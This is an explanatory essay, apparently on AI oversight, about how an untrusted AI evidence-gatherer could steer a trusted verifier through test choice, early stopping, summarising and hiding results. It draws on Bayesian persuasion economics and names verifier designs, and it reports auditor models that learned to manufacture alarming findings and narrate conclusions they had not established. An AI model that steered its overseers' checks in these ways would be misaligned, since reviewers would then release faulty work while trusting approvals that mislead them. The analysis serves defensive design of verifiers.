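# Can an untrusted AI steer a trusted verifier by choosing which evidence to gather?

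## Separating the gathering of evidence from the verdict

Companies use AI models to test software, audit other AI models and check the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. Much of this work consists of collecting evidence by choosing an input, running it, reading the output and then choosing the next input. A model may do this well and still not be fully trusted by its users, because training can leave a model with aims that nobody intended. One response is to divide the job so that the untrusted model gathers the evidence and a trusted verifier gives the verdict.

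The untrusted party, called the gatherer, decides which tests to run and when to stop. The trusted party, called the checker or verifier, turns the evidence it receives into a verdict. The checker may be a few lines of code, a statistical procedure, a person or a second AI model. The gatherer does not decide the verdict, but it still has some influence over it. Steering means changing how often the checker reaches a given verdict by choosing which evidence to gather, without forging results or tampering with the checker.

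Suppose a company has a new version of its payroll program. An AI agent writes and runs test cases, and a fixed checker reads the results and returns "release" or "hold". The claim being checked is that the program has no serious fault. We assume that the results are genuine, so if the record shows that the program computed a certain payslip in test 41, then it did. We also assume that the agent cannot alter the checker, whether by editing its code, changing its thresholds or replacing it.

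Making both assumptions hold takes engineering. *ActiveEvidence* (2026) describes a design in which an AI process requests images as evidence but is not trusted to keep complete records. A separate monitor handles every request, logs the response and its cost, and freezes the log with a commitment kept outside the process. If the untrusted process computed its own digital fingerprints, they would show only that its decisions followed its declared rule, not that the log was complete.

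With both assumptions in force, the agent still has four things to decide.

- Which tests to run. The payroll program may handle ordinary salaries perfectly and fail on employees who change tax code in mid-month, and an agent that suspects as much can stay with ordinary salaries.
- In what form to present the results. A thousand results can reach the checker as a full list or as one average error, and a fault that touches four employees disappears in the average. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, held data and verifier fixed and found that the choice among permitted numerical summaries could change the verdict.
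- When to stop. The agent can finish on a run of passes, or carry on after a failure in the hope of diluting it.
- Which results to disclose. This choice exists only under hidden testing, where the checker sees what the agent hands over. Under public testing the checker sees every test and its result.

### Where the arrangement is in use

Two verifiers from late 2026 separate evidence gathering from the verdict. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models propose and run checks on an agent's finished work, and fixed code computes the verdict. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), one model investigates and a separate component tests each of its claims against the source.

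Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models, is more widely known. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every one of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute relies heavily on Petri when evaluating whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations. The handover came with a third major version, which Meridian Labs had brought to release 3.0.9 by that month.

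In Petri, an auditor model starts from a short description of a scenario. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* reports more than 170 built-in scenarios and a default limit of 30 turns. The auditor invents a user, writes to the model under test (the target), reads the reply and decides what to write next. It can rewind the conversation and try something else. In the worked example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a person near the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. A separate judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy.

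So the auditor chooses the tests and, within the turn limit, when to stop, and the judge gives the scores. The judge receives the complete transcript with the abandoned branches marked, so testing within a single audit is public. "Genuine results" has a narrower meaning here than in the payroll case, because the auditor makes up the user and the output of any tools the target calls. Under the default settings, it does not make up the target's replies.

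### The case for separation

One advantage of dividing the work this way is that the checker can catch lies. An agent that falsely reports success gains nothing if the checker reads the record. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults, including fabricated claims and actions that had silently failed, in recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent, and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Across 637 pairs, their system caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. An ordinary AI judge that received the full record caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. The lies in these trials came from the agent under review, not the investigating model, but the remedy for both is to compare the claim with its source. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that the trials do not show how the system would perform against an agent trained to exploit it.

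The owner of a fixed checker can also study it beforehand. The payroll company can feed it thousands of old test records from programs whose faults later came to light, count its mistakes, and adjust it before using it with the agent. A model that investigates and judges in a single process is harder to examine this way, because its judgement depends on the path its investigation happened to take. Anyone who doubts a result can also rerun the test, which usually takes far less work than devising it.

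In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious version of the idea, in which a predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Whatever goal-directed behaviour the wider system needs, such as searching databases or running experiments, goes into separate code that people can audit. If this works, the judging component has no incentive to deceive anyone. But the argument requires that the observations the predictor learns from not be "adversarially curated". Bengio and colleagues also ask that any learned component that selects tool calls be judged only on whether it improves predictions, not on effects further downstream. An untrusted gatherer might break these conditions.

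Nor does it take a scheming model to break them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor model by rewarding it in one version with a Petri-derived score for how concerning the target's behaviour looked, and in another for identifying a behaviour that they had planted in the target. Under these rewards the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to narrate conclusions it had not established. A separate checker that ignores narration and reads only the target's replies would deal with the second habit. It would do less about the first, because replies that an auditor has extracted by pressure are real replies. (Rosu and Wang got much better behaviour by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by mixing in targets with nothing to find.)

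### Conclusive and partial evidence

Some evidence is conclusive, meaning that it settles a claim regardless of who selected it. A valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter who wrote it, and a counterexample refutes a general claim whatever the motives of the person who found it.

Sun and colleagues report an example from software. The task was to compute the dominant eigenvector of a small matrix (a direction that the matrix only stretches) and its eigenvalue (the stretch factor) faster than a standard library. One AI-written program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that is correct in algebra but can lose all its precision on a computer. The benchmark gave it full marks. Its correctness tests used one fixed random matrix of each size, and its speed test ran 100 more per size without checking the answers. The agent that wrote the program had tried 500 matrices per size from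 the same distribution and seen no failures. The verifier then tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix, with entries around 10²³ in one row and below 1 in the other, for which the program's answer fails the check printed in the task.

One failure showed that the program was incorrect, after thousands of passes had not settled the question. Anyone can run the program on that matrix and see it fail, so it doesn't matter how the verifier came to pick it.

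This is why separation is safe when the evidence is conclusive. Suppose the payroll checker releases the program only on a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and otherwise holds it. A hostile agent can withhold the proof, which lowers coverage, the share of cases that get a definite verdict, but it cannot cause a false acceptance. The proof could still prove the wrong thing, so the specification has to come from someone other than the agent. Sun and colleagues' verifier passed faulty work on two tasks because its checks used files the agent had modified as the standard of correctness.

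Most release decisions are made without proof that the program is correct. Ten thousand correct payslips are evidence for the program, perhaps strong evidence, but some other payslip may be wrong. Sanayei and colleagues build the same caution into their verifier. If an exploratory search fails to find something, the verifier does not conclude that it is absent from the material the search did not examine. How strongly a pass supports the program depends on how likely a faulty program was to pass that particular test, so it matters who chose the test and why.

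### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a fixed rule, such as "release if at least 95 of 100 submitted tests pass". It doesn't estimate how likely a fault is. It is easy to study and publish, but it counts a trivial test the same as a rigorous one unless its author wrote it to distinguish them.

The other two checkers are Bayesian. They start from a prior, the probability they give to the claim before the evidence, and arrive at a posterior, the probability after it. They accept the claim if the posterior reaches an approval threshold. Bayes' rule, which takes them from one to the other, is easiest to use with odds:

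posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the checker gives the payroll program a 60% chance of being sound, which is odds of 3 to 2. A sound program passes a test 90% of the time, and a faulty one passes 30% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds become 9 to 2 and the posterior is 9/11, about 82%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so the odds drop to 3 to 14 and the posterior to 3/17, about 18%.

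Before the test, the checker can work out how likely each result is. The chance of a pass is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which leaves 0.34 for a failure. The posterior it should expect on average is therefore

0.66 × 9/11 + 0.34 × 3/17 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60,

which is the prior again. This is no accident of the numbers. The probability of a result times the posterior after it equals the probability that the claim is true and that result occurs. Add this up over all possible results and what remains is the probability that the claim is true. A checker that updates correctly cannot expect, on average, to end up more confident than it began.

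The naive Bayesian checker treats the results it sees as if nobody had selected them. The other treats the report as something the gatherer chose to present, and estimates how likely the gatherer, given its aims, was to present it if the claim is true and if it is false.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern use an old puzzle to show why this matters. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Before the answer, a's chance of execution is 2/3. If the jailer names b, a naive update rules out the case in which b survives and lowers a's chance to 1/2. If the jailer names c, a's chance also falls to 1/2. The update lowers a's chance whatever the jailer answers, which violates the equality just derived. The mistake is to treat "the jailer said b" as equivalent to "b will die", when the answer also depends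 on how the jailer chooses if a is the survivor and either name would be true.

Naive updating is correct exactly when the report is equally probable in every situation it leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. This condition cannot hold in the prisoners problem. If b survives, the jailer is certain to name c, so the condition requires him to be certain to name c if a survives too. By the same argument, he must also be certain to name b if a survives, but he can name only one of them. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather infrequently.

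The payroll agent can exploit this under hidden testing. Suppose it privately runs five independent tests of the kind above and shows the checker one pass, if there is one. The naive checker's confidence that the program is sound rises from 60% to 82%. But a faulty program produces at least one pass in five with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and a sound program almost always does. The true likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, and the confidence of a checker that knows how the agent selects results rises only to 64%.

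However, that checker needs to know the agent's goals, how many tests it could have run, and what it would have shown in other circumstances. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for cases where naive updating fails and the process used to select the evidence is not fully known.

The two Bayesians can agree when testing is public. If the checker sees every test and result in full, and the agent knows nothing about the program that the checker doesn't, then the checker learns nothing from the agent's choice of the next test. The checker's expected posterior equals its prior whatever the agent does. But this constrains only the average belief, so the agent can still change how often the checker approves the program. With an approval threshold of 80% and no testing, the checker always holds the payroll program, because its prior is only 60%. If the agent runs the single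 test above, the checker releases the program 66% of the time, and its average belief is still 60%.

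## Theory when every result is public

Economists have shown that if a checker sees every result and updates correctly, a gatherer can win its approval in at most a fraction of cases equal to the checker's prior divided by its approval threshold. The gatherer can reach this limit, or come close, just by controlling when testing stops.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor (the gatherer) who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge (the checker) considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. The law then requires him to report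 the full outcome.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always returns "guilty" for guilty defendants and also returns it for three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get a "guilty" result. The probability of guilt after that result is exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

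The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, since she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones. If she had acquitted everyone, she would also have been right 70 times. The investigation produced information, because it cleared 40 people with certainty, but she would have acquitted them without it.

The prosecutor cannot improve on this design, because every acquittal is certain to be right and the evidence behind every conviction is only just strong enough for the judge. If some guilty defendants got an "innocent" result, he could give them a "guilty" result instead, which would add convictions and make a "guilty" result stronger evidence. If a "guilty" result were stronger evidence than the judge needs, he could add convictions by giving that result to more innocent defendants.

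Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a general method. They prove that a designer with a free choice of tests can produce any spread of posteriors whose average is the prior, so the designer can choose the spread directly. In the prosecutor's case, the chance of a conviction is 0 when the judge's belief is below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The best conviction rate he can get at a given prior is the height of the lowest concave curve that never dips below a plot of that chance against the judge's belief. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The prosecutor gains only because the chance of a conviction jumps at 0.5. If it rose in a straight line with the judge's belief, no investigation would help him on average.

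*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the same framework to an AI advising a person. The person tries to guess as many bits of a string correctly as possible, while the AI sees the string and its goal is for the person to guess 1 as often as possible. Even if the AI chooses whichever of its own best schemes helps the person most, the person scores at most 3/2 of what they would score from the prior alone. If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, as in the judge's case.

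### Control of stopping is enough

Few gatherers could order a test that errs on exactly three out of seven innocent people. Brocas and Carrillo had already found that a gatherer can influence a decision without designing the test. They published their model first as a working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), and then as a journal article, *Influence through ignorance* (2007). A "leader" can draw as many test results as he likes at no cost, and everyone sees each result as it arrives. He can't choose the kind of test or hide anything, and he knows no more than the decision-maker does. He decides only whether to draw another result or stop.

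In the payroll example, the leader is the AI agent and the decision-maker is the checker. Each test gives the right indication with probability θ, which is above one half, so a sound program passes with probability θ and a faulty one with probability 1 − θ. A pass multiplies the odds that the program is sound by θ/(1 − θ), and a failure divides them by the same number. The checker therefore needs to keep track only of n, the number of passes minus the number of failures:

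posterior odds = prior odds × (θ/(1 − θ))ⁿ

The agent wants the program released, and the checker releases it if the posterior is at least α. The agent's best policy is to keep gathering evidence while the posterior is below α, because the checker would hold the program anyway and another result could only help. It stops once the posterior reaches α, because another result could only hurt its chances. It gives up below α only when the posterior is so close to zero that reaching α is very unlikely.

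The success rate of this policy follows from the fact that the average posterior equals the prior. Let p be the prior, and let q be the chance that the posterior climbs to α before it falls to some low level L at which the agent gives up. Testing ends at α with probability q and at L otherwise, so

qα + (1 − q)L = p, which gives q = (p − L)/(α − L).

As the agent becomes more persistent, L shrinks towards zero and q approaches p/α. No policy can achieve a higher approval rate. The checker approves only at posteriors of α or more, so the average posterior, which is p, is at least α times the approval rate. This argument does not require the tests to be alike, so it also covers an agent that picks each test from a menu based on earlier results.

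To find how many faulty programs get through, note that the agent always stops at exactly α. Of the programs released, a share 1 − α is faulty. Those make up (p/α)(1 − α) of all programs, and faulty programs make up 1 − p of all programs, so the share of faulty programs that the checker releases is

p(1 − α)/(α(1 − p)).

Brocas and Carrillo derive the same formulas in more steps, by solving the equations of a random walk separately for each state of the world. The following results are for a prior of 0.3.

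| Approval threshold α | Highest approval rate | Share of faulty programs approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 10.7% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 30.3% | 0.4% | 1% |

The row for 0.5 matches the prosecutor's result exactly, including the conviction of three in seven innocent people. An agent that can only choose whether to gather one more piece of evidence or stop does as well as one that can design any test.

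The formulas no longer contain θ, the accuracy of the tests. More accurate tests give fewer wrong answers, but each wrong answer moves the posterior further in the wrong direction, and the two effects cancel. To go from a prior of 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) to a threshold of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1), the evidence has to favour soundness by a factor of 21. The probability that a faulty program ever produces evidence that strong is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, whether the evidence comes from a few accurate tests or many poor ones.

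This assumes that n can take any value, not only whole numbers, a simplification that Brocas and Carrillo acknowledge. Real tests move the posterior in jumps. Suppose a sound program passes each test three times in four and a faulty one passes one time in four, with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. One pass lifts the posterior to 0.5625, which overshoots the threshold. Even with unlimited tests, the agent then wins approval in only 0.3/0.5625, or 53%, of cases instead of 60%.

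Limiting the number of tests hinders the agent only slightly more. If it can run at most five of these tests and stops as soon as passes outnumber failures, the checker releases the program 50% of the time. If a company makes the agent run all five tests every time, the checker releases the program 34% of the time. This requirement hardly affects sound programs, 94% of which get through when the agent may stop early and 90% when it may not. For faulty programs, the figures are 31% and 10%. The tests, the checker and the threshold are the same in both cases, so the freedom to stop early triples the rate of false acceptance.

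Letting the agent blur the results as well may not help it. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) study a sender who watches a continuous stream of evidence and can both blur what the receiver sees and decide when to stop. Delay leaves the sender worse off, and each extra unit hurts at least as much as the last. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the sender does best to pass everything on and persuade only by choosing when to stop. Blurring never produces a given set of final beliefs sooner on average, and it makes the time needed less predictable. Their receiver knows how the sender blurs the evidence and allows for it, but a naive checker would not.

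### Steering without deception

In all of these examples, the agent steers the checker without deceiving it. Programs that the checker releases at a posterior of 56% are sound 56% of the time, so comparing its stated confidence with its record would reveal no discrepancy.

The checker has no reason to become suspicious when the agent stops at a convenient moment, if the agent has seen only what the checker has seen. Under that condition, the decision to stop reveals nothing, and neither does the choice of the next test. Brocas and Carrillo contrast this with the silence of a party known to hold information, which is a bad sign. A party who has declined to look does not know what it would have found. For the same reason, the checker never gains by refusing to look at a result that the agent offers.

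The checker loses the evidence that the agent never gathered. The judge is right in 70% of cases when she could have been right in all of them. Whether that counts as harm depends on the alternative, because she does no worse than she would with no prosecutor but much worse than she would with an honest investigator.

Past results can mislead anyone who uses them to set a threshold. A threshold guarantees only a minimum probability that a released program is sound, and a steering agent brings every approval down towards that minimum. In the five-test example, where the threshold is 0.5, 79% of the programs that the checker releases are sound if the agent always runs all five tests, because the evidence often ends up well above the threshold. If the agent stops early, the figure falls to 56%, so a company that chose the threshold based on the earlier record would release a larger share of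 unsound programs than it expected.

USC's press release *Too Much Information?* (2008) illustrates the idea with a drug company that must publish all its studies. If early trials find no short-term side effects, the company may choose not to run follow-up trials before it starts selling the drug. Brocas advises a party in this position to "stop once you reach that level" of confidence, since further evidence might lower it. The release also describes how ignorance can backfire. Merck funded a study of whether its painkiller Vioxx worked against colon polyps, and the study, released five years after the drug went on sale, found a significantly higher risk of heart attacks. By 2008 Merck was involved in a $4.85 billion settlement. If it had avoided earlier trials, its reason may not have been the one in the model. A company that steers a regulator this way also fails to learn about its own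 drug, and an AI agent that wants its program released may not mind the same ignorance about its program.

The prior matters as much as the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent can get 4.8% of faulty programs approved if the prior is 0.3, 11% if it is 0.5, and 44% if it is 0.8. If the prior is already 0.9, the agent does not need to run any tests, and every faulty program is approved. A good reputation raises the prior and so lets the agent get more faulty programs approved, which is a problem when the reputation comes from earlier approvals that the agent also influenced.

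### Committing to a stricter threshold

The judge could do much better if she could publicly commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor would then have to keep investigating until the probability reached that threshold. She would convict a third of defendants, including everyone who is guilty, and be right in 96.7% of cases instead of 70%.

The announced threshold works only if the prosecutor expects the judge to keep to it. If the prosecutor stops when the probability of guilt reaches 0.6 and refuses to go on, a conviction is more likely than an acquittal to be right, and the judge will be tempted to convict. A prosecutor who expects her to give in will stop at 0.5, as before. A checker made of fixed code has an advantage over a human judge here, because it applies the announced threshold even when its owner would rather accept the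 evidence offered, as long as the owner does not overrule it.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a setting where research costs money and delay hurts both sides. An "informer", such as a drug company, pays for research whose results are public, and wants approval whether or not the product is good. An "evaluator", such as a regulator, wants to approve only good products. The paper compares three ways of dividing authority between them.

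Under informer authority, the informer can ask for approval once, and the evaluator must approve or reject. The informer stops as soon as the evaluator is just willing to approve, and abandons the research if the evidence becomes so bad that continuing isn't worth the cost. As the cost of research shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the one that Kamenica and Gentzkow found. An informer who decides from moment to moment whether to continue can therefore get the same result as the prosecutor, which suggests that the prosecutor example doesn't depend on his sticking to a single design chosen in advance.

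In the arrangement that Henry and Ottaviani call no commitment, the evaluator can respond to a request for approval by waiting for more research, but cannot promise anything in advance. Since she does not pay for the research, she waits for more evidence than the minimum. This makes approval harder to reach, so the informer gives up sooner when early results are poor, and some good products never get approved.

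Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator fixes the threshold before the research starts. With free research and no cost of delay, she would choose a very high threshold and get full information, with no errors of either kind. When research is costly, she chooses a threshold above the bare minimum but below the one she would hold out for without commitment. A slightly easier target keeps the informer researching for longer after bad news, and she gains more from that than she loses by approving a little early. Both the evaluator and the informer do better than they would without commitment.

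Henry and Ottaviani relate these arrangements to the history of US drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies decided when to market a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After a toxic solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, a 1938 law created a formal approval process, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, led to an agency that can set its standards before trials begin.

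They also find that if research is expensive enough, informer authority is better for society than evaluator commitment, because strict thresholds make informers give up on good products and slow approval delays benefits. But their measure of social welfare includes the informer's own gain from approval. That makes sense for a drug company, whose profits are part of the economy. A payroll company has no reason to count its AI agent's desire for a release as a benefit, and if only the evaluator's interests count, commitment is the best of the three arrangements. Even then, the checker will hold many sound programs if the threshold is so high that the agent sees little chance of reaching it and gives up, or if the agent's testing budget runs out first.

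### Checkers that can leave or buy evidence

So far the checker has waited until the gatherer finished. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) lets the checker, here called the receiver, stop listening and decide at any point. The gatherer, or sender, takes time to produce evidence and the receiver takes time to absorb it, and both lose utility for as long as this continues.

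The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no better off than if she had acquitted everyone, so if listening takes her any effort at all, she should acquit at once. Che and colleagues prove that persuasion can always break down this way in equilibrium, however little effort listening takes. The receiver leaves because she expects only evidence that would barely reach the threshold. The sender, who has a moment at most, does try for that evidence because it is quick to get, so she is right that listening is not worthwhile.

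There are better equilibria when listening takes little effort. Suppose the judge expects the prosecutor to continue until the probability of guilt is either zero or 0.6. She will then be right in 80% of cases instead of 70%, which may be worth her time. The prosecutor has a reason to continue past 0.5, because if he pauses there, the judge waits for the rest of the evidence instead of convicting. Her expectation works much like a commitment to a stricter threshold. As the effort of listening goes to zero, almost any outcome between the prosecutor's favourite and full disclosure can be an equilibrium. Theory alone therefore does not predict how much the receiver will learn, because that depends on what each side expects of the other.

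The sender in this model also chooses what kind of evidence to look for. When the receiver is nearly convinced, the sender runs tests that could reveal a fatal problem but probably won't, and the receiver's confidence grows with each test that finds nothing. A payroll agent, for example, would spend another hour looking for crashes. When the receiver is about to leave, the sender tries something that will probably fail but would convince the receiver immediately if it worked. For the payroll agent, that would be a single impressive demonstration.

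Another defence is to let the checker buy its own evidence. This would help the judge, who is undecided at exactly 0.5 and would benefit from even a little more evidence. Brocas and Carrillo analyse a decision-maker who can learn the truth at a cost c and who chooses between accepting, rejecting and a safe middle option. The middle option always yields 1, while accepting or rejecting yields 1/α if right and nothing if wrong. Accepting at a posterior of μ is therefore worth μ/α on average, and learning the truth before acting is worth 1/α − c. The decision-maker accepts without buying the truth only if μ is at least 1 − αc, so the leader has to keep drawing results until the posterior reaches that level.

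With α at 0.9 and a price of 0.05, the effective threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.955. If the prior is 0.3, the share of bad cases that the decision-maker accepts falls from 4.8% to 2.0%. She never pays for her own investigation, because the leader always supplies just enough evidence to make it not worthwhile. But if the price is above (1 − α)/α, which is 0.11 here, the option to investigate independently has no effect. Many AI-written programs may be too expensive to test for this threat to work, since companies hand testing to an agent precisely because doing it themselves costs too much.

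### What the bound requires

The p/α bound relies on the checker's posterior averaging out to its prior, which happens only if the checker has the probabilities right. For every test the gatherer might choose, the checker must know how likely each result is if the program is sound and if it is faulty, including how the results of different tests depend on one another. A thousand passes on nearly identical salaries give little more evidence than one, and a checker that treats them as independent will soon be certain of something it has hardly tested. Being right about most tests is not enough, because the gatherer can choose the ones the checker is wrong about. The bound does not apply to a fixed rule such as "release if 95 of 100 tests pass", because such a rule has no posterior.

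A wrong prior also does damage, although the damage is easier to calculate. Suppose the checker uses a threshold of 0.9 and believes that 30% of programs are sound, when only 10% are. If it is right about the tests, it still approves no more than 4.8% of faulty programs. But because more programs are faulty than it believes, up to 30% of its approvals can be wrong, rather than the 10% its threshold implies.

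The bound also assumes that the gatherer knows no more about the program than the checker does. If the gatherer helped write the payroll program, knows where it fails, and tests only elsewhere, a faulty program will pass more often than the checker's figures allow, even though every test and result is public.

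## Theory when the gatherer can hide results or knows more

With public testing, the approval rate can be at most the prior divided by the threshold. This limit does not hold if the gatherer can hide results and the checker takes what it sees at face value.

Suppose the payroll agent privately runs ten tests, each of which gives the right indication 70% of the time, and shows the checker three passes. The prior probability that the program is sound is 0.3. A naive checker multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each pass:

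posterior odds = 3/7 × (7/3)³ = 49/9,

which is a probability of 49/58, or 84%. But the agent would have shown three passes whenever it had at least three. A faulty program passes each test with probability 0.3, so the chance that it produces fewer than three passes in ten is

0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.38.

The other 62% of faulty programs produce the three passes, and so do 99.8% of sound ones. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 0.998/0.617, or about 1.62. The odds that the program is sound rise only from 0.43 to 0.69, which gives a posterior probability of 41%.

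With a threshold of 80%, the naive checker releases 62% of faulty programs. Under public testing, the agent could get at most 10.7% of them through. If the agent runs twenty tests instead of ten and still needs only three passes, the naive checker releases 96% of faulty programs.

### Silence as bad news

A checker that knows the agent ran ten tests can assume that every result it doesn't see was a failure. If the agent shows three passes, the checker infers seven failures, and the posterior falls to 1.4%. An agent with seven passes therefore does better by showing all seven, which raises the posterior to 93%. An agent with six passes shows all six, since the checker would otherwise assume it had fewer, and the same reasoning applies to every lower number of passes. The checker therefore learns every result, even though disclosure is voluntary.

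Economists call this unravelling and credit it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) explains that if gatherers with different findings all give the same report, at least one has better findings than the average and gains by revealing them. The argument requires that disclosure costs nothing, that the checker can verify what it receives, and that everyone knows the gatherer has the information.

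Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why the last condition matters. Suppose a test always reveals whether a program is sound, unless it crashes, which it does half the time. Each program has a 90% prior probability of being sound, and the checker releases it if the probability is at least 80% after the agent has had a chance to report. An agent that finds a fault can pretend the test crashed. Of 100 programs, 90 are sound, and the checker gets no report on 45 of these because the test crashes. It also gets no report on the ten faulty programs, five because the test crashes and five because the agent hides the result. A program without a report therefore has a 45/55, or 82%, chance of being sound, so the checker releases it. The checker ends up releasing all ten faulty programs, compared with five if it could see the test.

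In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022), the gatherer designs a test that produces evidence only some of the time. When the test is unreliable enough, the gatherer designs it to report only whether quality is above or below a cut-off.

### What the cost of testing tells the checker

Even if the checker can't tell how many tests the gatherer ran, it may know when the gatherer would have given up. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, study a gatherer that always wants approval, pays for each test, and can run as many as it likes. After enough failures, it concludes that the claim is probably false and that further tests are not worth the money. A gatherer with a false claim reaches this point more often, so a success is evidence that the claim is true.

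The amount of evidence needed depends on what the gatherer stands to gain. In one of Felgenhauer and Schulte's examples, each test is right seven times in eight, the prior is 50%, and the checker can require just a single success.

| Value of approval, in units of the cost of a test | When the gatherer gives up | Posterior after one disclosed success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After one failure | 87.5% |
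| 6 | After two failures | 81% |
| 8 or more | Never | 50% |

In the last row, the gatherer keeps testing until it succeeds, even if it knows the claim is false, so its success is no evidence that the claim is true. Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that a small environmental group can persuade a regulator with evidence that would not be enough if it came from a large company.

The checker can respond by requiring more successes. When approval is worth four tests, requiring two successes raises the posterior from 87.5% to 97%. The gatherer still gives up if its first test fails, but a false claim that passes one test by luck now has to pass another. The share of false claims that win approval falls from 12.5% to 3%, while the share of true ones falls only from 87.5% to 86%. The overall approval rate drops from 50% to 45%. But if the requirement is too high, the gatherer never starts. If the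 tests are too inaccurate, there may be no requirement that discourages gatherers with false claims without also discouraging those with true ones.

Unravelling does not work here, because the gatherer decides after each result whether to continue. The checker can work out the gatherer's plan but not how many tests it ran. Felgenhauer and Schulte contrast this with a 2009 model by Emeric Henry, in which the researcher fixes the amount of research in advance. In that model the checker can deduce the amount, so unravelling works.

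If tests are free, no number of successes can persuade a checker that understands the situation. An AI agent that can run a test for a fraction of a cent is close to this position. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that cheaper computing has had a similar effect in economics, where authors may now need more robustness checks to be convincing. Appendices in the journal *Econometrica* grew from about 6% of a paper in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

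The conclusion changes if the gatherer can make its tests more accurate. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the gatherer designs each test. It persuades the checker less often than it would under public testing, and it supplies better information. In *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer, 2017), the gatherer's best outcome is to run a single test that true claims always pass and false claims pass with a probability equal to the cost of the test divided by the value of approval.

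To see why, suppose each test costs the gatherer 5% of what approval is worth. After an unfavourable result, the gatherer knows that the claim is false, so another test can succeed only by error. If the test errs on more than 5% of false claims, the gatherer will try again, and the checker, knowing this, will discount any success. A 5% error rate is therefore the highest at which the gatherer would stop after one failure. With a public test of its choice, the gatherer could have got 25% of false claims approved, given a prior of 50% and an approval threshold of 80%.

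This gatherer therefore becomes more honest when tests are easy to run, while Felgenhauer and Schulte's gatherer becomes impossible to believe. The outcome depends on whether the gatherer has a test that almost never errs. An agent testing payroll software may be able to build such a test for a narrow claim about a single tax rule, but probably not for the claim that the whole program is free of serious faults.

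Felgenhauer also considers a checker that must spend effort to find out how a test was designed, as a manager must spend time reading an agent's test code. If testing is public and the gatherer can choose any design, needing even slight effort to inspect the design prevents all persuasion. The gatherer would choose a test that only just reaches the threshold, and such a test is not worth the effort of inspecting. If nobody inspects the design, the gatherer may as well run a test that everything passes. Hidden testing can allow some persuasion, because a checker that inspects an unexpectedly weak design can suspect that the gatherer is also hiding bad results, which gives the gatherer a reason to design a better test.

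### When hidden testing helps the checker

A gatherer that must publish everything it finds may prefer not to investigate. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that a decision-maker can therefore be better off when testing is hidden. The agent in the paper's model wants to withdraw an unsafe product and keep a safe one, but it has a lower safety standard than the decision-maker.

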